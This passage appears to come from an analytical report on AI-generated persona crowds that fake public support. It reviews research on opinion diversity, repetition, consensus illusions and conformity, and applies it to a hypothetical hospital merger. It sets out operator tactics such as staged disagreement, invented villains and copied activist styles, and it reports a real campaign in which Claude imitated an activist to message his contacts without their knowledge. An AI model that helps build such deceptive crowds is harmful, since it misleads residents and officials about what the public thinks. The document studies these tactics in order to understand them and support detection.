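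Conversation removed much of the variety that full biographies added. Biographies increased the number of distinct opinion categories by 46% when the personas answered separately, but by 15% when five of them talked in a group for three rounds. When Yao told groups to seek disagreement, they produced more opinions but not more widely spread ones. A general instruction to argue may therefore fill a staged debate with replies without adding a new position. Yao did not test groups in which each persona had a side to defend, like the writers on Savushkina Street.

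Bang and colleagues did better by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its own party. They assigned every persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. One Democrat, for example, was somewhat more conservative than most on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Personas with less interest in politics disagreed with their party more often. The researchers then adjusted the answers statistically to match totals from real surveys. On one survey, this reduced the correlation between unrelated opinions in the Qwen model to 1.10 times the human level, close to the ratio of 1.06 they found between two human samples.

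Giving the personas lasting disagreements also kept them stable. Other remedies, such as longer backstories, instructions to be diverse and higher temperature, added variety mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. When asked the same question twice, Qwen personas with these other remedies gave answers on opposite sides of the scale in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Humans asked again after ten days did so in 8.1% of cases, and the personas with lasting disagreements did so in 7.4%. An operator who relies on randomness could end up with a nurse persona that supports the merger on Monday and opposes it on Thursday.

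More advanced models have not solved the problem by themselves. GPT-6.1-Sol was the strongest model in the comparison but produced the narrowest range of opinion. The test may have put it at a disadvantage, because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the smaller models answered them one at a time. The new personas helped only partly. They clearly beat the ordinary personas with one kind of statistical adjustment, but with another they did worse than a simple instruction to hold mixed views. GPT-6.1-Sol had applied each stated disagreement to every question on the subject, so a persona slightly to the right on climate gave right-leaning answers to every climate question.

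The range of opinion is therefore narrow only by default, and an operator can widen it by writing the missing positions into the persona descriptions. The operator must know who disagrees about what, because Bang and colleagues found that a stated disagreement on one issue did not carry over to others. An operator who only wants support for the hospital plan has no reason to do this.

### Copying a movement's quarrels

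An operator can also vary the personas by copying the arguments of real people. Supporters of the hospital plan already argue on the county's page about the bus and the opening date, and a model that reads their comments can write similar ones. The personas then disagree about things real supporters care about, which an operator writing from another country might never have thought of. But people who want to keep the old hospitals don't post among the plan's supporters, or have stopped, so the model has no examples of their position to copy, and the personas don't argue for it either. A network of pro-Trump reply accounts may have worked this way in 2025, when it split over the Epstein files at the same time as the president's real supporters.

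Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, tested how well GPT-4 imitates members of two partisan Reddit forums from the 2016 American election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. They removed a comment from a thread, gave GPT-4 the author's comments from the previous year, and asked it to write the missing comment as that person would. They did this for 387 users of the Trump forum and 100 users of the Clinton forum, with more than 5,000 comments in each forum.

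Both communities leaned toward their own candidate, but 22.3% of the user histories in the Trump forum were against Trump, and 11.0% of those in the Clinton forum were against Clinton. In the comments that GPT-4 wrote for these users, opposition to the candidate almost vanished. Personas that imitate a movement may therefore lose some of its dissent.

The researchers also gave the model invented comment histories. A history that favored the candidate led to favorable comments more than half the time, while a hostile history led to hostile comments less than 30% of the time. GPT-4 apparently agreed more readily than it objected. Olejnik's newer models had less trouble, but their instructions stated the stance, so they did not have to infer it from old comments.

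The loss of dissent is probably smaller than the users' histories suggest. The real comments GPT-4 replaced tended to be neutral about the candidates, and a user who disliked Trump in 2015 would not necessarily have said so in every thread in 2016. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so any failure to recognize hostility could affect both the writing and the scoring. It is now an old model, and Cirulli and colleagues ran it with its randomness set to zero.

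Operators can copy a real person's writing style but supply the opinions themselves. Anthropic describes a campaign, which it labels GTG-84006, aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. One member of the campaign had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, then used Claude to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts didn't know that an AI was helping to write the messages. Most of the campaign's output also replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of the 2022 protests in Iran, with the organization's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

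### Real movements are narrow too

Bounded diversity is weak evidence of fraud because real movements also select for agreement. People join r/HillaryClinton because they support Hillary Clinton, and people who change their minds tend to leave. A union that sends its members talking points may prompt fifty letters with as little range as the Kenyan tweets. Those letters also have low source independence, but fifty real members chose to write them.

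The survey studies compare AI personas with the general public, which makes the personas look stranger than they would in a campaign. Bang and colleagues base their personas on a long-standing finding in political science that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is found mainly among people who follow politics closely. Those people are also the most likely to comment on a county's hospital plan. Personas whose opinions are too consistent to resemble the electorate's could therefore still pass quite well for a group of activists.

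A narrow range of opinion is weak evidence that a crowd is synthetic if genuine campaigns are often narrow too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten crowds supporting local plans is synthetic and that 90% of the synthetic crowds are narrow. If 80% of genuine campaigns are also narrow, finding that a crowd is narrow raises the chance that it is synthetic from 10% to only 11%. Even if just 20% of genuine campaigns were narrow, the chance would rise to 33%, and two out of three narrow crowds would still be real. Anyone trying to tell a fake crowd from a real movement therefore needs to know how narrow comparable movements usually are.

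A wide range of opinion doesn't prove that a crowd is genuine, either, as the paid villains on Savushkina Street showed.

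## How people judge the size of a movement from the voices they see

Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz (1969) tested how a crowd's size affects the attention it draws. On a busy New York street, between one and fifteen people working for the researchers stopped and looked up at a sixth-floor window for a minute. When one person looked up, 42% of passers-by also looked up and 4% stopped walking. When fifteen people looked up, 86% of passers-by looked up and 40% stopped.

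The passers-by behaved sensibly, since looking up takes only a second and fifteen people rarely stare at a window for no reason. Unlike the participants in Asch's conformity experiments, they were under no pressure from the group to agree. But even in a genuine crowd, the last few to arrive may be looking only because the others are, so the fifteen may not all have noticed something independently. The researchers recorded what people did, but not how many others the passers-by thought were interested in the window.

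### Two conclusions from one count

A reader who counts forty replies in favor of the hospital plan, and assumes that one supporter in a hundred comments, might estimate that the plan has 4,000 supporters. Each AI persona among the commenters inflates that estimate by a hundred. The reader may also conclude that a plan with so many supporters is probably a good one.

Readers can reliably estimate a movement's size from replies only if the replies come from different people who hold the view, as the fifty letters from union members do. To judge the view's merit from the replies, readers also need them to come from independent sources, which the union members' letters largely do not. A synthetic crowd meets neither requirement.

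Counting voices works well when people judge separately. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier use mathematical arguments and simulations to show that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, they find that participants also infer accuracy and competence from convergence.

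### How much dependence costs

A standard formula from statistics gives the number of fully independent voices that would be worth as much as n partly dependent ones:

effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two voices. It is 0 if people's mistakes are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same mistake. If each voice's error has variance σ², the average of n independent voices has an error variance of σ²/n. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and dividing σ² by that gives the formula for the effective number of voices.

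| Correlation ρ | Effective voices among 40 | Effective voices among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation ρ is above zero, the effective number of voices can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the crowd. At a correlation of 0.1, growing the crowd from 40 to 1,000 adds fewer than two effective voices. If one operator decides what every persona thinks, ρ is 1 and the crowd counts as one effective voice. The effective number of positions is a separate measure of how many opinions a crowd contains. A thousand people who reached the same conclusion separately would have one position and a thousand effective voices.

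The formula assumes that every pair of voices is equally correlated, which is rarely true. Suppose 500 residents form their opinions independently and an operator adds 500 personas who all share one opinion. About a quarter of all pairs are then perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated, so the average correlation is about 0.25. With that average, the formula gives about 4, meaning that an average weighing all 1,000 opinions equally is only as informative as an average of about 4 independent ones. A reader who could identify and ignore the personas would still have 500 independent opinions.

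Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a similar result. Suppose that each voice favors a claim by 1.5 to 1, meaning that a person is 1.5 times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. For ten independent voices, the ratios multiply:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

A reader who began with even odds should now think the claim 58 times as likely to be true as false. If one operator wrote all ten messages, the odds should be only 1.5 to 1, because the other nine messages add no evidence. Even 1.5 to 1 assumes the operator is honest. If the operator would have praised the hospital plan whatever its merits, the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

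Readers usually don't know whether ten messages come from ten independent people or one author, and even a little doubt makes the messages much weaker evidence. Suppose a person supports the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent people would all support a true claim only about six times in a thousand, while ten messages from one author always agree. A reader who sees a 1% chance that one honest author wrote all ten should lower the odds that the claim is true from 58 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1. At a 10% chance, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. People who gather because they already agree would be unanimous more often, but their unanimity would also be weaker evidence.

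So a perfectly rational reader would discount most of the crowd's apparent weight as evidence at the first hint that its voices share an author. Experiments show that real readers are much slower to do this.

### Repetition and apparent popularity

The most direct evidence on size comes from Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. They told 177 students that five New Jersey homeowners had met to discuss whether the state should preserve open space. One group read one supportive comment from a homeowner named Jim, another read three comments from Jim, and a third read the same three comments attributed to Jim, Mark and John.

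Students who read one comment estimated that 57% of New Jersey homeowners supported preservation. Three comments from one person raised the estimate to 66%, and comments from three people raised it to 72%. Repetition by one person therefore had part of the effect of hearing from three people.

Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person repeating an opinion three times was on average 90% as influential as three people. This figure seems to compare the raw ratings, which makes repetition look more powerful than it was. By that method, a single comment in one study was already 79% as influential as comments from three people. Repetition in that study raised estimates above the single-comment level by only 40% to 60% as much as three people did, depending on the question. In another study, with only 60 students, one Napster employee who repeated himself had about as much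 influence as three who agreed.

The pattern held even among students who correctly remembered that there had been only one speaker, so they were not simply losing track of who had spoken. In another experiment, the researchers printed an email from a member of an invented Belgian party either once or three times, making the extra copies look like a software fault. The copies raised the estimated share of party members who agreed with the email from 38% to 44%. The effect was just as clear among the nearly nine in ten participants who knew that they had read identical copies from one person.

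Weaver and colleagues explain this by familiarity. When an opinion comes to mind easily, people feel they have heard it often, which in ordinary life usually means that many people hold it. To test this, the researchers measured how quickly participants recognized words such as "tree" and "nature" after reading the comments about open space. Repetition sped up recognition, and participants who recognized the words faster gave higher estimates of support. The link was modest, so familiarity probably explains only part of the effect.

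Repetition by one member misleads people less when they already know the group. When a member of the invented Belgian party asked three times for a more moderate position on abortion, students' estimate of the share of members who agreed rose from 43% to 63%. When a member of the US Republican Party made the same request, repetition made no significant difference, because the students already had a good idea of where Republicans stood.

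This protection may not last long. In the final experiment, Princeton students read comments calling for the university to open professional schools, an unpopular idea on campus. Students who estimated campus support immediately were not swayed, whether the three comments came from one student or from three. Other students spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article before giving their estimates. In that group, three comments from one student raised the estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale, and comments from three students raised it to 4.66. A county resident who knows that the neighbors oppose the hospital plan might dismiss the forty replies while reading them but later remember the plan as fairly popular. An official in the capital who has never met the neighbors would have less information for judging the replies from the start.

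In one respect, the results for repetition understate what a synthetic crowd can do, because Jim's readers could see that he was one person. Readers of forty personas see forty different names, like the students who read Jim, Mark and John and gave the highest estimates of support. All of these results concern size. The homeowners had supposedly met for a discussion in every version of the first experiment, and nobody asked the students how freely they thought the group had argued.

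How readers encounter the voices may also matter. Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed 227 Americans a stream of news headlines, each beside a photo of the person who had shared it. Some headlines appeared three times, either from one person in the same words or from three people in different words. Participants later estimated the percentage of social media users who would believe each headline. They put the figure at 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for those repeated by one person and 59.9% for those repeated by three.

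In this experiment, unlike the first New Jersey one, one person repeating a headline seemed to have as much effect as three people sharing it. Participants barely remembered the difference, recalling an average of 1.8 sharers for headlines with one and 2.1 for headlines with three. Weaver and colleagues had printed the comments together with the speakers' names, as in a thread of replies, while Pillai and Fazio scattered the repetitions among dozens of other headlines, as in a social media feed. An operator may therefore gain more from extra names in a thread than in a feed. Sharing a headline is also a weak sign of belief compared with a persona's comment such as "Shut it tomorrow." Only 11.5% of participants suggested, unprompted, that people had shared the headlines because they believed them or thought they were accurate.

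### Agreement that rests on one source

Other experiments tested whether agreement persuades people, which has more to do with how they judge a position's merit than a movement's size. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty (1981) gave students arguments for a new comprehensive exam. Several speakers who each gave a different argument were more persuasive than one speaker who gave them all. One speaker who gave three arguments was no more persuasive than one who gave a single argument. Harkins and Petty later found that the advantage of several speakers shrank when participants thought the speakers had worked together. The participants seem to have valued the extra speakers as separate sources of information.

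Weaver and colleagues suggest that the repeated arguments failed in Harkins and Petty's 1981 study because students already knew that their classmates disliked the exam. This would fit the Weaver team's results for familiar groups, but Harkins and Petty never asked participants how popular the exam was.

People seem much worse at discounting repetition when several writers cite the same expert. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The four optimistic articles each cited a different expert in one of these groups, and all cited the same expert in the other.

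Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the group that read two articles, agreement was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants could generally pick out the experts' names from a list afterward, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

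Participants may have assumed that each of the four journalists had checked the expert's work, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax. The students had no expertise of their own, and the essays that agreed all contained the same six facts. The results for four sources and for one source still differed by only a point.

In another version, the researchers first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose agreement among separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose agreement based on one source. Among those who chose separate sources, four experts raised their agreement by 20 points and one expert raised it by 14. This difference was not significant either, but with only about 40 people per group, the test could easily have missed moderate discounting.

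People did give less weight to repeated citations of one source when the claim depended on an eyewitness. In the last experiment, the articles reported that a bear had appeared at a high school. Four articles citing different students raised belief by 23 points, but four citing the same student raised it by only 4. Readers evidently understand that repeating one witness's account doesn't add witnesses. They may find it less obvious that four economists are better evidence than one, since all four might be working from the same data.

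Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, tested this explanation in three experiments. The illusion appeared when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent of one another. When the researchers strongly emphasized that they were, participants found them more persuasive than a single repeated source. Some participants also trusted repetition because they thought an expert whom everyone cited was especially credible, which is reasonable if journalists choose their experts carefully.

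The hospital replies could exploit both kinds of claim. Whether the merger will improve care is a matter of judgment, like the future of Japan's economy, so readers might not care much whether forty supporters got the idea from one report. "Nine hours my mum sat in that dump" is a witness statement, like the bear sighting. Readers would probably discount such stories if they knew that one person had invented them all, so the operator needs each one to seem to come from a different family.

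### When readers begin to discount

Most experiments on the illusion used only three or four supporting messages, far fewer than a synthetic crowd can produce. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) used up to ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*. Participants read mock posts from different news outlets about genetically modified crops, starting with one post for the crops and one against, then three batches of three posts in favor. They rated their agreement after each stage. Some saw a new expert in every supportive post, and others saw the same expert each time.

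Agreement rose by a similar amount in both groups after the first batch. It then leveled off among people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise among those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, produced the same pattern. People may therefore need time to notice that a consensus has only one source.

The experiments covered only one subject, on which most people have no strong opinion. The researchers also excluded participants who misremembered the experts in certain ways, such as those in the single-expert group who picked more than two names. The remaining participants were better than average at tracking sources, so ordinary readers may take longer to discount a repeated source, or may not discount it at all. The result still helps an operator with many personas, because the limit applied to a repeated name and the operator can use a new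 name in every post.

People also differ in how well they discount agreement that comes from a shared source. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, showed 78 Americans mock social media posts about 60 real-world claims. Almost everyone moved toward the consensus, and many people changed sides. For most, it made no difference whether the people who agreed had used separate sources, and according to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently preferred an independent consensus. A consensus was more persuasive when the claim was more likely to have a factual answer.

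The number of posts can matter more than the number of people behind them. In *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus* (Ransom, Perfors and Stephens, 2021), 344 people rated claims on 20 subjects before and after reading replies. Four of the replies took the same side. The researchers varied whether those four came from one person or four, whether they made one argument or four, and how many replies took the other side. In a statistical model of the results, an advantage in the number of posts shifted agreement nearly twice as much as an advantage in the number of people. An operator with a single account can therefore get some of the benefit of a crowd by posting often, though using separate names adds to it.

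### What varied tone adds

If an operator has forty accounts with different names paste the same sentence, the identical replies suggest a common author, because people who agree about a hospital rarely choose exactly the same words. In Han's account of the paid commenters in China, two users apparently at opposite ends of the country gave themselves away by posting identical text. Giving each account a distinct voice removes this clue. The nurse and the man with the football crest seem to have had different experiences, so a reader has no obvious reason to suspect that their support for the merger has a common source.

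Experiments support the first part of this argument. People sometimes discount agreement when they can see that it has a common source, as they did with the bear sighting and with speakers who had worked together. The rest is inference, which assumes that readers also treat identical wording as a sign of a common source, and that changing the tone is enough to keep them from discounting the agreement. None of these experiments compared a crowd that copied and pasted its messages with one whose members had distinct voices.

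The closest evidence gives little support to the idea that variety itself persuades people. In their first experiment, Pillai and Fazio showed 262 people headlines three times, either in identical words or in versions from different news outlets that varied in wording, detail and tone. Participants rated new headlines 3.64 on average on a six-point truth scale, compared with 3.84 for identical repetitions and 3.81 for varied ones. The small difference between identical and varied repetition could easily have been due to chance. Ransom and colleagues found that four different arguments were slightly less persuasive than one argument stated four times in slightly different words, possibly because the extra arguments were weaker.

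These results don't rule out the narrower claim that variety prevents suspicion. People often share headlines word for word, so identical headlines are no sign of fraud. Identical personal stories, such as one about a mother's nine hours in a waiting room, would be much more suspicious. Ransom and colleagues also reworded every post, even when the argument stayed the same, so participants never saw four people post the same sentence.

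The illusion of consensus also weakens the case for varied tone. If readers trust four articles that openly cite the same expert, an operator may gain little by hiding a common source from them. Varied voices would matter more for readers who give less weight to agreement from a single source, such as the 23% who consistently preferred independent agreement, or people who have already read dozens of replies. They might also matter more because the operator is hiding something worse than a shared source. Four journalists who cite one economist have each judged that economist worth citing, but a single operator controls all forty personas. A reader who discovered this might dismiss all forty replies, whereas the experiments on shared experts gave participants no reason to suspect deception.

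Researchers could directly test whether distinct voices make a movement look larger by showing some people comments from forty supporters who each write differently, and showing others near-identical comments under the same forty names. Both groups would then estimate how many separate people wrote the comments and what share of the county agreed with them. If their estimates were similar, varied tone would have little effect on how large the movement looked, though it could still help the accounts get past moderators.

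## What visible disagreement does to a crowd's credibility

An operator who has the hospital supporters quarrel about the opening date assumes that a little disagreement makes a crowd look genuine, that a genuine-looking crowd persuades more people, and that readers take the range of views they see for the full range of reasonable opinion. Researchers have studied something close to each of these assumptions, though mostly with police line-ups, persuasive messages and newspapers. They have also found that a single dissenter can make other people more willing to disagree, which would work against the operator.

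### Agreement that looks too good

The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted any defendant whom every judge voted to condemn to death. The Talmud explains this by a rule that the court must wait a day before sentencing, in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) justify the acquittal statistically in *Too good to be true*, arguing that when every judge agrees, something may have biased them all.

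They work this out for a police line-up. Using figures from an eyewitness experiment, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

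If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three out of three witnesses identify the suspect, then falls to about 59% after ten unanimous identifications. A fair line-up with a guilty suspect would produce ten straight identifications only about once in 700 times, so a biased line-up becomes a serious alternative explanation. Guilt is more likely if one or two of the ten witnesses fail to pick the suspect. On the same assumptions, nine identifications out of ten make guilt about 82% likely, and eight make it 97% likely.

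Dissent is a good sign in the line-up only because a biased line-up rarely produces it. A reader who applied the same reasoning to a thread would trust one with thirty-two supporters and eight opponents more than one with forty supporters, but an operator can write the eight opponents too.

The calculation also concerns real dissent, from witnesses who don't identify the suspect. In the hospital thread, the equivalent dissenter is someone who wants to keep the old hospitals. Two supporters who argue over spring or autumn have, in effect, picked the same suspect. Their argument can reassure only a reader who takes any disagreement as a sign of independent thinking.

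Gunn and colleagues show how people should reason, but in practice people seem slower to suspect unanimity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes conformity experiments in which a student sat among six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Only a few students showed any suspicion. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people in Bern, of whom only three recognized the experiment or suspected that the others were actors.

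Many of Asch's students doubted that the answers were independent. They thought the others might be "sheep" following whoever spoke first, but they still went along. The students could see that the others were real people. Someone reading comments can't, and may be quicker to wonder whether forty commenters who agree are really forty people.

In David Wilder's 1977 experiments, several small groups influenced participants more than one group with the same total number of members. Two pairs of people, for example, had more influence than one group of four. People seem to treat the members of a group as sharing one view, so each extra member adds little. An operator could exploit this by having some hospital supporters write as nurses, some as parents and some as bus passengers, each with their own reasons. But Wilder's groups all took the same side, so his result doesn't show that supporters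 gain anything by arguing with each other.

### Objections with and without answers

One-sided messages give only the arguments for a position, while two-sided messages also mention arguments against it. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, pooled the results of many experiments comparing the two. He found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing arguments, but less persuasive when they left those arguments unanswered.

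Daniel O'Keefe reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 review. It covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to the psychology blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

One explanation is that people discount a speaker who seems to be hiding something, so a speaker who brings up the other side gains credibility. Allen's results fit this explanation, but not the rival prediction that which kind of message worked better would depend on whether the audience already favored the speaker's position.

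Of the staged debates described so far, the Savushkina Street threads, where two colleagues answered the villain, most closely match the successful kind of message. The hospital personas answer only one another's minor complaints. Because two-sided messages raise the opposing case itself, this research supports hiring a villain more than staging a quarrel among supporters.

An operator also can't control what happens after the personas post. If a real resident writes that ambulances will take twenty minutes longer to reach the villages, and none of the forty supporters replies, readers see an unanswered objection.

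Even a thread in which one persona plays the villain and another answers the objections is only loosely comparable to a two-sided message. The speaker in a two-sided message may seem honest because they admit there is a case against their own side, but nobody in the thread concedes anything. Readers might see the whole thread as fair, or they might just see one person losing an argument.

An operator shouldn't expect much from the technique either. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to present one side or two. The typical choice had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were. A new study could plausibly find either a benefit or a loss, so the option that works better on average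 doesn't reliably help in a particular case.

### The limits of the debate

The idea that a lively argument can hide a narrow range of opinion long predates AI personas. Its best-known advocate, the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky, argues in his interview book *The Common Good* (1998) that the smart way to keep people obedient is to limit the range of acceptable opinion but "allow very lively debate within that spectrum". He says this makes people feel that they are thinking freely, while the limits of the debate reinforce the assumptions that everyone in it shares.

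Chomsky's standard example is the Vietnam War, which he discusses in a 1986 interview published as *Propaganda in the US vs in the USSR* (1992). In the major American media, hawks argued that the United States could win if it kept fighting. Doves replied that it probably couldn't, or that the war cost too much and killed too many people. According to Chomsky, both sides assumed that the United States had a right to fight in South Vietnam, and the media excluded anyone who called the war aggression. He argues that Soviet citizens could recognize the official line as propaganda because the state announced it, while Americans had more trouble recognizing an assumption that nobody stated.

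Chomsky attributes the limits of this debate to media owners, advertisers, journalists' need for access to officials, and the way people who don't fit in drop out or lose their jobs. Most of those who remain believe what they write, and he doesn't think anyone scripts the debate. With a synthetic crowd, a single operator would copy this pattern deliberately and decide what goes unsaid.

He claims that the published debate is narrower than the range of views people hold, and that this narrow debate changes what its audience thinks. The two claims need different evidence.

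The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range of views among powerful officials. Critics outside government get a hearing while officials disagree, but largely disappear from the news once officials stop disagreeing. He tested the idea on the case of American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

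Two coders went through the index entries for all 2,148 relevant articles and editorials in the *New York Times* between January 1983 and October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies, and only 139 from domestic sources outside government. Bennett then divided the period into 17 intervals and compared opposition to the policy on the paper's opinion pages with the opposition its news stories reported from officials, nearly all of them in Congress. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how he measured editorial opposition.

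Congressional opposition collapsed in 1986, after the White House and its allies had accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Congressional opponents' share of the opinions in the *Times* fell from an average of 19% to 5%. The paper's editorial opposition fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although three of its regular columnists still opposed the war. Bennett considers this the critical test. He argues that if the paper had been weighing the policy on its merits, a victory won by intimidation should have made its opposition more vocal.

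The evidence is good for one newspaper and one issue. One weakness is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by what the *Times* reported, so both halves of the comparison come from the same newspaper.

Page (1996), in *The Mass Media as Political Actors*, reports that columns in the *Times* covered a limited range of views, arranged almost symmetrically around the paper's own position. This would have put the paper's position in the middle of the debate, where it could look moderate to readers. An operator could do the same for a position by writing one persona who wants the hospitals closed tomorrow and another who wants to wait two years.

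Critics mainly fault Bennett for underestimating other sources of dissent. In *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, Althaus and colleagues (1996) studied coverage of a crisis between the United States and Libya. They found that journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources for views opposed to the dominant policy. Journalists also gave some American officials too much weight and others too little, so the news did not simply reproduce the official debate. Bennett's method could have missed such foreign dissent because he treated the opinions of the Nicaraguan government and the contras as canceling each other out. *Unamerican Views*, an international comparison, argues that the hypothesis doesn't apply outside the United States.

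The effect on the audience has much weaker support, and the strongest evidence against it comes from Bennett and Chomsky themselves. Public opposition to the contra policy held steady in the Harris poll, averaging almost 60%, while opposition in the *Times* came and went. In the same interview, Chomsky cites a 1982 Gallup poll in which more than 70% of Americans called the Vietnam War "fundamentally wrong and immoral", the position he thinks the debate had excluded.

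Chomsky answers that the narrow debate worked on educated people, who read more of it, but failed on everyone else after years of popular protest. He says good studies show this but doesn't name them. He might be right, but if a decade of narrow debate in the national media left most people holding the excluded view, forty comments on a county website are unlikely to make such a view unthinkable.

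Narrow coverage may do more to change what people believe about one another. Bennett suggests that by the summer of 1986, a reader of the *Times* could have concluded that the public supported funding the contras. The newspaper referred to opinion polls only 30 times in 1,860 news stories, and only five of those references appeared in headlines. A county resident might likewise still want to keep the old hospitals but come to think that hardly anyone else does. That resident would be underestimating the size of the opposition, though Bennett did not test whether readers made this kind of mistake.

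None of the studies described here varied the range of opinion in a fake crowd while keeping its size and tone the same. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much disagreement within a narrow range adds to the effect of many distinct voices. The studies also didn't measure whether people thought the crowd had debated freely, or which positions they considered reasonable after reading the discussion.

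### One dissenter

Asch's experiments are the best reason to think that staged disagreement could backfire. People matched the lines wrongly less than 1% of the time on their own, but Asch's 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time when they faced a unanimous majority.

Enlarging the majority beyond three people made little difference. Students erred 31.8% of the time against three opponents and 31.2% of the time against fifteen. Breaking the majority's unanimity mattered far more:

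| The rest of the group | The student's errors |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same wrong answer | 36.8% |
| One person gives the right answer | About a quarter as many |
| One dissenter gives a wrong answer closer to the truth than the majority's | About a third fewer, most of them moderate |
| One dissenter gives a wrong answer further from the truth than the majority's | 9%, all of them moderate |

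A dissenter who was more wrong than everyone else therefore helped students about as much as one who was right. This dissenter didn't support the correct answer, and apparently helped just by showing that a person could disagree. If the same holds in a comment thread, a villain created only to lose the argument could still encourage residents who privately want to keep the old hospitals.

Asch's moderate dissenter, who disagreed with the majority but was still wrong, is the closest parallel to a crowd with bounded diversity. Students still made about two-thirds as many errors as they did without a dissenter, and Asch concluded that the dissenter largely controlled which errors they made. By that reasoning, a persona who wants the closures delayed until maternity care has moved could draw doubters toward a delay and away from keeping the hospitals open.

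However, a simpler explanation may be that Asch's students preferred the milder of two wrong answers, whoever gave it. Their errors were also moderate when the dissenter gave the extreme wrong answer and the majority gave the moderate one.

Asch also tested what happens when support disappears. In one version, a partner gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority. Before the switch, 18 of 27 students were completely independent. Afterward, the students gave in about as often as those who had faced a unanimous majority from the start. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. An operator might therefore do better with a persona who opposes the hospital plan and then announces a change of mind than with one who argues and falls silent. But a reader who opens the thread later would see the objections and the change of mind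 together, and might react differently.

### From lines to opinions

Whether a county should close two hospitals has no visible right answer, unlike a comparison of line lengths. Franzen and Mader tested both kinds of judgment in Bern. Their participants sat with five actors and made errors in 33% of the critical rounds with the lines, close to Asch's result. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced the errors to 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, part of an atlas of replications, also lists a successful replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, with an error rate of 35.4%.

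Participants then heard the actors agree on an answer to each of five political questions before answering yes or no themselves. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader describe this as a conformity rate of 38%, but the figure compares two crowds pushing in opposite directions. Without a group that answered alone, it doesn't show how far one crowd moves people from the opinion they would otherwise give. An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which they review, included such a group. In it, 19% of people answering alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those under group pressure. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, which makes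 them more like people who read comments, but there were only 90 of them.

The actors in the Bern experiment were always unanimous, so it doesn't show how a dissenter affects conformity in political opinions. Vernon Allen and John Levine had studied the effect of dissenters in the late 1960s. They confirmed that a dissenter more extreme than the majority reduced conformity when people judged lines, but found that such a dissenter made little difference when people gave opinions. To resist the majority on opinions, people needed someone who shared their view.

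In a 1971 experiment on visual judgments, participants conformed less when they had an ally, even one who wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well. An ally with normal eyesight reduced conformity more.

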